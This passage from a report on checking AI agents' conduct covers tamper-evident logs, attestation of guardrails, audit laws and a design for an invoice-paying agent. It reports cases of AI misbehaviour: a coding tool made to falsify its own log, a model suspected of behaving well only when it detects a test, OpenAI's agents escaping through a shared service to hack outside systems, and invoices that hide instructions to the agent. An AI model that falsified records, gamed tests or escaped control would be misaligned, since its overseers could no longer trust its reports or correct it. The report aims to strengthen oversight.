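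This hash chain makes tampering evident only if the person who alters an entry can't also rewrite the hashes that follow. An engineer who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash with a short program, producing a chain as consistent as the old one. Signing the entries doesn't help if the firm holds the signing key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a service that approves or refuses agents' tool calls, acknowledges that detecting a complete rewrite of its chain requires a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere.

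### Merkle trees

The bank may want to check a single entry, such as the refused connection that would have leaked the passwords. With a chain, it would need data from every later entry to connect the entry it is checking to the latest hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

To build the tree, the gateway hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash is left, called the root. Altering any entry would change the root.

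In a log of eight entries, the firm can prove that entry 3 is included by giving the bank the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The bank hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and should get the root.

A proof for a log of n entries needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the log adds only one hash. For a log of about a million (2^20) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, according to the documentation of the logging software Quipu-Log. The bank doesn't have to see any other customer's entries.

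The firm also has to show that it hasn't dropped old entries since the last check. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach require an untrusted logger to prove both that individual events are still present and that the current log agrees with earlier versions. The second proof, called a consistency proof, is also short.

### An outside witness

These proofs don't protect the bank if it has the wrong root. The firm could edit the log, build a new tree and send the bank the new root with a valid proof. It could also keep one log for the bank and another for a regulator, which is called a split view.

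A witness prevents this by keeping the roots outside the firm. A draft internet standard (Mih, 2026) defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that receives signed statements of the log's state, checks that each is consistent with the earlier ones, and keeps or countersigns them. If the gateway sends its root to a witness every minute, the firm has about a minute to alter an entry before the witness's copy would expose the change.

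A witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a split view, according to a mailing-list message from the logging project Sigsum (2022). The firm might show a different version of the log to another witness, so the bank and the regulator need to agree on which witnesses count.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log of this kind for agents and published its roots on a public blockchain. The blockchain can serve as a witness for organisations that have not agreed on one. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, without recomputing the later hashes, and counted how often their software detected the changes.

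| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain could not reveal changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. If there was a second version of the log, only the published roots revealed it, because each version was consistent by itself.

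The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Their design also encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. Cost and confidentiality are therefore weak reasons for not keeping such a log.

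However, the firm cannot use the published root to restore an entry it has lost. An intruder who takes over the machine can also write false entries from then on, and the chain will preserve them.

### Actions that never reach the log

A log can pass all these checks and still omit the action that matters. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log kept by aider, a coding tool, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check, but a separate record kept outside the tool exposed every falsification.

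Logs can also omit events without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, 19 records had gaps from this or a similar cause. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

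Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose the coding agent either makes three permitted connections in March and logs them, or makes and logs the same three but also makes a forbidden one that it doesn't log. The log, its hashes, its signatures and the witness's copies are identical in both cases. Anyone who judges from these alone has to reach the same verdict in both, so they can't safely conclude that every connection was permitted.

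The bank can rule out a forbidden connection in March only with evidence that neither the agent nor the team running it controls. But a single genuine log entry showing such a connection is enough to disprove the firm's claim. Signed logs are therefore more useful for disproving an operator's claim than for confirming it.

### Remote attestation

The bank would have more reason to trust the gateway's log if it knew exactly which program was writing it. Remote attestation provides a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, including from the operator's administrators. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a procedure that would work like this for the gateway:

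1. The firm publishes the gateway's code, and the bank computes the hash that this code should have.
2. When the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, called the measurement.
3. The program asks the hardware for a statement containing the measurement and a hash of some data, such as a request and the gateway's response.
4. The hardware signs the statement with a key that the firm cannot extract. The chip maker or cloud provider vouches for that key.
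5. The bank checks the signature, compares the measurement with its own, and confirms that the data hash matches the request and response it received.

A bank without the expertise to check attestation evidence can delegate the task. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* separates the relying party, here the bank, from a verifier that appraises the evidence and passes on the result.

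### Proving that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues used attestation against developers who advertise a guardrail but don't run it. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, responses or tool calls. They put the guardrail in a public wrapper program, which the hardware measures, and loaded the developer's private agent into the wrapper. This lets a user confirm that the guardrail ran while the agent's instructions stay private.

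They tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. The checks caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered responses. Running inside the trusted environment made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The server cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one that could run the agent.

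The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it worked. Llama Guard 3, the guardrail tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against it until harmful responses get through. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered only the program that called it, and users had to trust the service to run the right model.

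The wrapper must also prevent the agent from running arbitrary commands inside the trusted environment, where it might disable the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only instructions, not executable code. A coding agent has to run commands, so the firm would need to run them on a separate machine and send the results through the wrapper. Jin and colleagues also warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

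### Attesting an audit

A user may also want to know that the model answering her is the one an auditor tested. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer sends an encrypted model to a trusted execution environment, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the hashes of the model, questions and code to the score. When users later query the model in another such environment, that environment checks the model's hash against the statement and attaches a proof to each answer.

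The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the model's weights. This would have helped with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak tests, where outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's results applied to the released version.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype on ordinary processors with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model with eight billion parameters. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without the trusted environment and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The trusted environment therefore multiplied the cost by 2.2, and the prototype cost about 48 times as much as running the model the usual way, on a graphics chip. They expected graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. The largest models need several chips, and in 2025 that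 protection did not extend across more than one.

Attestation also can't improve a poor test. If a model behaves well because it detects the test, as Apollo suspected of Astra, the hardware will sign a genuine but misleading score.

### Who owns the machine

Every attestation requires trust in the hardware's maker and in whoever physically possesses the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one attestation technology, states that the technology's security model assumes that AMD is trustworthy and that the host will not physically attack the chip.

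In 2025 researchers showed that such attacks were practical by placing a device between a computer's memory and its slot and watching the encrypted traffic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the encryption turns identical data at the same address into identical ciphertext, which let the researchers extract secrets. SC Media reported that one attack, TEE.fail, used cheap off-the-shelf electronics and could obtain the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could sign an attestation for a program that never ran. SC Media also reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix.

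How much this matters depends on where the firm runs its agents. If it rents servers in a guarded data centre, its engineers can't easily attach anything to the memory, and the bank mainly has to trust the cloud provider. A large AI developer with its own data centres is both the operator and the host, so attestation would protect its customers from a hacker or a remote administrator, but much less from the company itself.

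Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several makers, so that those relying on the result can choose which maker to trust. This would give outsiders stronger evidence, but a flaw in any one of those products could then leak the model or the test questions.

### The reference monitor and joint design

The best argument for designing prevention and proof together rests on the reference monitor, the Orange Book's central mechanism. Anderson (1972) introduced it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* as tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to analyse completely.

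Anderson's panel was advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Teams of testers had broken into every system they tried, but the panel did not think that fixing the flaws they found would make a system secure. Even if a team failed to get in, nobody would know how secure the system was. One Honeywell operating system, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too big to analyse completely.

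A reference monitor is also a good place to produce evidence. Suppose the gateway checks each request from the coding agent, writes its decision to the log, gets a receipt from the witness and only then opens the connection. If the agent has no other way out, it can't make a connection that the log omits. This would rule out an unlogged connection in March, which better signatures could not do. Closing a route around the gateway would then make both the agent safer and the log more complete. A separate recorder that only watches the traffic could miss a connection that still goes through.

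Public logs of website certificates put similar pressure on the companies that issue the certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that they intend browsers to eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would force issuers to log every certificate they want people to use.

Several recent designs for agents combine control and evidence in this way. In *aiAuthZ*, a service on a separate machine from the agent adds each decision to a hash chain. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent and the enforcement service both sign a receipt as soon as the service has evaluated an action. Zhao advises operators to send important actions through a gateway that the agent doesn't control, and to have the gateway write its own record. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running such a gateway in a trusted execution environment,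 so that outsiders can check that its code matches a published program.

### Where joint design falls short

The argument depends on the agent having no way to act except through the gateway. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) sets the same condition for its own reference monitor for agents. Attestation identifies the gateway's program but doesn't show how the firm has connected its network or which other passwords the agent holds. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a shared software service, and an attested gateway elsewhere on the network could have kept signing accurate statements during the escape. Someone still has to inspect the network and search for other routes.

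The mechanism also has to be small enough to analyse. A short program can check an address against a list, but it can't tell whether an email to an approved client contains another client's secrets. Judging that may take a model like Llama Guard, which has eight billion parameters and is far harder to analyse than the Honeywell system that Anderson's panel considered too big. Joint design therefore works best for simple rules about destinations, amounts of money and required approvals.

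Attestation also complicates urgent repairs, because each change to the gateway's code produces a new measurement that the bank has to accept. To keep attackers from reading the code, the firm could show it privately to an assessor, who would publish only the approved hash. The bank would then have to trust the assessor.

A single gateway is also a single point of failure. An attacker who takes it over can open a forbidden connection and leave it out of the log, so both prevention and evidence fail. That is a good reason to compare the gateway's log with a record that someone else keeps.

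Anderson's panel relied on the Air Force to protect the machines and employ trustworthy people. The bank can't assume the firm will do either. The firm can use the same gateway to prevent harmful actions and to prove to outsiders that it does, but someone outside the firm has to hold the roots and check the measurements.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) goes further by proposing that whoever receives an agent's action should attest to having received it. This would work well for a payment, because the receiving bank has its own reasons to keep accurate records. It would not help with the stolen passwords, because the thief who runs the receiving server has no reason to issue a receipt.

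## The White House accord, state laws and audit levels

In most of the cases so far, AI companies decided for themselves whether outsiders could check their controls. In 2026, American governments began to press the largest developers to allow such checks. Illinois passed a law in July that requires yearly audits from 2028. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise to have outsiders assess their controls.

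### The four layers

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Mascellino also reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

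The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording of each. The last column shows what each layer might look like at the software firm with the coding agent.

| Layer | What the company promises | At the software firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | The gateway, and the engineers who run it |
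| Internal team | Ensure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Colleagues who regularly try to get data past the gateway |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | An outside tester who does the same |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive everyone's reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Directors who read both sets of results |

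Controls can work "as intended" without being good enough. If the firm meant its gateway to ignore traffic to the software-download service, the gateway would be working as intended even while the passwords left by that route. OpenAI's security alert of 27 June arguably worked as intended too, since it reached the on-call staff, who then advised that the evaluation could continue. A SOC 2 auditor also judges whether the controls are well designed. An auditor under the accord could judge this too, but a company could keep its promise without having the design assessed.

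None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the directors are the relying party. This could do a lot to prevent harmful actions if the directors act on bad news, but a bank choosing an AI supplier might learn only that an audit took place.

### The three lines model

Large companies will recognise most of this from the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, published in 2020. The first line is the people who provide a product and manage its risks, such as the gateway's engineers. The second is specialists in risk, security or compliance, who monitor and challenge the first line. The third is internal auditors, who examine the work of both. The board oversees everyone, and outside auditors provide additional assurance.

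The important boundary is between management and internal audit. Engineers and risk specialists answer to managers, while internal auditors answer to the board. Governance Authority's glossary entry *Internal Audit Independence* describes reporting to the board as a common way to limit managers' influence over the areas under review.

The accord doesn't clearly separate auditing from management. Its internal team checks the controls as an auditor would, but must also make sure that someone fixes the problems, which is normally a manager's responsibility. The wording on the board committee mentions "internal and external auditors", so the drafters may have had a separate audit department in mind. But a company could give the job to a security team that reports to the same executive as the engineers.

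Who the team reports to matters most when an executive does not want to hear its findings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those executives might also have ignored a checking team that reported only to them. If the team had reported to the directors, it could have warned them instead.

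### Auditing one's own work

American law is much stricter about the auditors of company accounts. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rules, which Congress reinforced in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an audit firm may not audit its own work or act as the client's management, so it cannot design a listed company's accounting systems or financial controls and then audit them. It can point out a weakness and suggest a remedy, but the company or another firm has to carry it out. A committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor, and the partner in charge has to hand over the audit after five years.

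Congress passed the act after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which promotes AI auditing laws, cites Andersen's own collapse as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. That is true, but Andersen faced the same risk when it approved Enron's accounts, and the risk did not make the firm careful.

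The accord has no rule against auditors assessing systems they designed. A consultancy could design an AI company's monitoring system, report a year later that it works, and still call itself independent. Under AIUC-1, by contrast, AIUC helps repair the agents it then tests, but a separate auditor makes the final decision.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour, leaving businesses and regulators unsure how far to trust either. She also worries about what happens when a developer disputes a serious finding or tries to narrow its scope. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and outside review of the assessors'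 work.

Desai's company would probably gain business from such rules, as would A-LIGN, another audit firm. A-LIGN's commentary on Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also calls for rules for auditors, partly to keep those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

This interest is a reason to be careful about the details. Qualifications designed around checking documents would suit established audit firms and might exclude small research groups that are better at finding faults in models. The interest does not weaken the main criticism, because anyone can read the accord, which is about a page long, and see that the definitions are missing. Their absence matters in practice because if OpenAI's narrow November pilots satisfy the accord, another company could claim that something much weaker does too.

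### What state and European laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are binding and closely resemble one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, explains that all three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the three states' threshold, pose such a risk.

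| Law | Who must prevent harm | Who must check | What becomes public | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers, by writing and following a safety framework | State bodies, using reports from the developer; no compulsory outside audit | The framework and a report on each new model | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, in the same way | A state office, using reports from the developer; no compulsory outside audit | The framework and a report on each new model | 1 January 2027 |
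| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers, in the same way | An independent auditor every year, as well as the state | The framework, a report on each new model, a summary of the audit and a redacted audit report | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, under the code, usually outside evaluators | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to reduce risk | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

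All four leave the developer to decide how to prevent harm. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains why California took this approach. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules might lock in methods that don't work, but waiting to regulate could leave people exposed to serious risks. California therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices. They must disclose evidence about those practices, and government bodies can verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* adds that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that carry out evaluations.

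The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could apply quite often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

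None of these laws would help the bank much. The software firm only uses a model, so it isn't a frontier developer. The state laws also concern catastrophic risk, which in Illinois means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A leak of one bank's customer records would almost certainly fall short of that.

Even the Hugging Face intrusion might not have counted as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 72 hours in Illinois and 15 days in California. Most parts of the Illinois definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and were being tested on their hacking skills,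 so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require yearly audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The bill that the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes how an audit works:

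1. The developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including access to people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that she reads it on the premises and takes no copies.
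3. She reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls in detail. The report also covers her methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

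As in a SOC 2 audit, the auditor checks the company against its own description of its practices. The law lists ten subjects that the safety framework must address, but the developer decides how strict to be on each. A developer could therefore write a lenient framework, follow it, and receive a clean report.

The developer also picks the auditor. Even Gujarat's old rules limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and let the regulator decertify dishonest auditors. The Senate's audit provisions have neither safeguard. They also let an auditor examine controls she helped design, although she would have to disclose the conflict.

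State officials also see only redacted reports, so the attorney general may be unable to read the passage that explains a serious failure. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows.

Employees may fill some of these gaps. From January 2027, large developers in Illinois must let staff report concerns anonymously, send those who report monthly updates, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. An employee who saw a colleague ignore an alert could then reach the board without first asking a manager.

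### Rules for the auditors

California has started by regulating auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition, which testified on the bills, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing. California's frontier law does not require anyone to hire the registered auditors. Illinois will require audits but has no register of its own, which a developer could partly make up for by choosing a California-registered auditor.

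Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers put advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

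Illinois lets a developer follow designated federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules require audits at least as strict as the state's own. Congress could still override state law outright.

The accord's signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. An industry body could draw on engineers who know the systems well and revise its standards quickly, but the companies would be setting the standards for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues instead propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The proposed body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

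### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit could have found, since one honest, competent audit may last three weeks and another three years. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which all assess AI systems and could benefit from wider use of audits.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Rough cost |
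| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, the ability to turn filters off, and some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problems in the system she examined | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some access to models' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, computing records, safety cases and staff interviews | Direct evidence supports the conclusion in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
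| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, internal safety communications, and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is highly likely to be true of the whole company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Strong enough to verify an international treaty | Several million dollars a year |

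Brundage and colleagues call these costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

More access also helps an auditor avoid being right about the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

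- **She examines the best-behaved product.** An audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 could have been entirely accurate and still missed the agents that OpenAI was testing without their usual safeguards.
- **The system changes.** After the audit, the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter.
- **Safe parts combine badly.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that links many actions together.
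- **The weak point is elsewhere.** A company may protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its models exposed.

All four can mislead an auditor even when the company is completely honest.

### What an auditor assumes about the developer

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it. She can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests but cannot detect deliberate concealment.

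An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats some of the company's tests, compares its written rules with what staff actually do, and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. This should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. But she still assumes that her samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving her, so she could miss a secret training run.

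AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. A large training run uses a lot of computing power, so an auditor with complete computing records can look for use that the company has not explained. The audit still depends on the assumption that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on it where the stakes were very high.

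Only AAL-4 assumes that the company has plenty of money and skill and will cheat whenever it can. At this level, several audit teams work separately, inspectors arrive unannounced, and employees can earn rewards for exposing hidden computers. Testers also attack the verification equipment. Even with these measures, someone could invent a new way to cheat.

If the software firm had all four audits, its gateway and the gateway's threat model might be the same in each. But the evidence would have to withstand very different threats, from an engineer's honest mistake at AAL-1 to a second, hidden internet connection at AAL-4.

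Neither the accord nor the Senate's text of SB 315 specifies an audit level. An AAL-1 audit could satisfy the accord. Illinois's requirements on access and internal controls are closer to AAL-2. AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, while Illinois lets the developer pay.

### Costs and objections

Audit fees are a weak objection to the Illinois law. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest developer covered 0.2% of its yearly revenue. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so they presumably thought they could afford the audits. Desai is more concerned about smaller developers, which Illinois exempts. They could still have to pay for similar audits if customers begin to demand them from everyone.

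The fines are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. A developer that skipped its first AAL-2 audit might therefore pay no more in fines than the audit would have cost. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent.

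The risk to confidentiality is more serious. An auditor with full access learns things that competitors and hostile governments would like to steal, and she may work for several rival companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest using monitored devices and secure rooms on the company's premises, and dividing sensitive work among teams. These measures reduce the risk but slow auditors down and make it harder for any one of them to see the whole company.

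Critics can also argue that the science isn't ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but AI safety has few of them. A law that fixed particular tests might encourage developers to train for those tests. These are good reasons to be modest about what an audit can establish about a model's goals, but audits of ordinary controls need not wait. An auditor needs no new science to find out whether monitors cover every test or who answers an alert, and gaps in monitoring and alert response were among OpenAI's main failures before the Hugging Face intrusion.

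Companies also complain that rules differ between states. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to have become a national standard in practice. The second view seems more accurate for the main duties. Developers don't yet face conflicting state audit requirements, since only Illinois requires audits.

Brundage and colleagues warn that compulsory audits could also become a box-ticking exercise, with developers looking for cheap and undemanding auditors. Illinois has banned fees that depend on results, but its audit provisions include nothing like Gujarat's random assignment of auditors or its backchecks. Auditors must recommend improvements where they find material deviations, but those provisions don't require developers to adopt them. The state's emergency management agency must report by January 2029 on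 any changes the law needs, and by then it should have the first audits to examine.

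## A worked design for an agent that pays invoices

The accord and the state laws leave companies to design their own controls. This section uses an invented company and invented figures to show what designing for both prevention and proof might involve. The company pays suppliers' invoices for 2,000 client businesses. Its agent reads the invoices and makes 200,000 payments a month from one account at the company's bank. The company is the operator, and the clients are the relying parties because the money is theirs. The bank, unlike the one in earlier examples, only holds the account and carries out the payments.

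### Keeping the bank credentials away from the agent

The company has to prevent three kinds of bad payment. A fraudster may send an invoice that copies a real supplier's but gives a different bank account, or that hides an instruction to the agent in its text. The agent may make a mistake, such as paying an invoice twice or reading $1,900 as $19,000. Someone may also steal a credential and use it to request payments.

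Fraud attempts are common enough to plan for. In a survey of 750 American finance staff by the software vendor Yooz, 70% said either that someone had tried to defraud their organisation through a payment in the previous two years or that they couldn't be sure nobody had (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams*). The figure is hard to interpret because it includes people who were unsure.

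The Frontier Model Forum cites a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta". An agent is much more dangerous if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. One proposed remedy is never to give an agent all three abilities. The invoice agent has to read untrusted invoices and private client records, so the company restricts its communication with the outside world. The agent can only propose payments, and a gateway outside the model makes them.

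The gateway is an ordinary program that holds the bank credentials. The agent sends it the client's name, the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number. The gateway ignores any account number on the invoice and looks up the supplier's account in a list of approved payees. It then checks that nobody has already paid the invoice and that the payment is within the caps before telling the bank to pay. A false account number on an invoice therefore can't redirect the payment, even if the agent misses it. Someone who steals the agent's credential can only propose payments to suppliers already on the list.

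Fraudsters will then try to get onto the list. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments gives one identity the powers that decades of financial controls have kept separate. At this company, the agent can't edit the list. A separate team adds suppliers and changes their account numbers, after calling each supplier on a phone number the team already had.

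People also approve unusual payments. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent can pay a $3,800 invoice from an established vendor by itself, but a $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs two human approvers. *Provable Compliance* (2026) adds that when two people must approve, both approvals must refer to the same hash of the transaction. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one payment and make another. The company should set the threshold high enough that approvers have time to read what they approve. If people had to approve even 5% of the payments, they would have nearly 500 to review every working day and would probably start approving them without reading them.

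### The largest loss

Suppose the gateway limits each client's payments to $20,000 a day, and that someone notices a bad payment and freezes the client's account within three days. The most that one client can lose is

cap per day × days until payments stop = $20,000 × 3 = $60,000.

The clock has to run until the payments stop, which may be well after the first alert, as it was in OpenAI's September escape. The gateway should apply the daily cap to whatever the client has paid in the previous 24 hours. If the cap instead resets at midnight, a theft that starts at noon and lasts 72 hours touches four dates and can take $80,000.

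A fault or theft that affects all 2,000 clients at once could cost $120 million in three days. The company can't set a total cap much below its normal payment volume, but it can set a low one for payments to accounts that its staff added or changed in the past month. Thieves usually need such an account, and ordinary business involves relatively few of them. A company-wide cap of $100,000 a day on these payments would limit the losses from them to $300,000 over three days. It would not limit duplicate payments to established suppliers, though the company could probably recover most of those.

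A limit on the number of payments can reduce the loss further. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved one alternative recipient for each payment but expects to use at most one of the alternatives. A cap on the total sent to alternative recipients must be at least 12, in case the largest payment goes to its alternative recipient.

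Now suppose an attacker controls the agent, and the largest payment, of 12 units, should go to its alternative recipient. Under the amount cap, the attacker can send that payment to the old recipient and all three payments of 4 to their alternatives, which misdirects 24 units. If the gateway allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect at most 12 + 4 = 16 units.

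The benefit is smaller in more realistic data. Zheng and colleagues found reductions of about 16% to 17% with one set of adapted payment amounts and under 3% in another test. There is no benefit if all the payments are equal. They also prove that, unless the gateway learns in time which plan is current, no rule can get below 16 in the example without blocking a legitimate plan. The invoice company is therefore better off holding payments to a changed account until its staff have called the supplier, whenever the due date allows.

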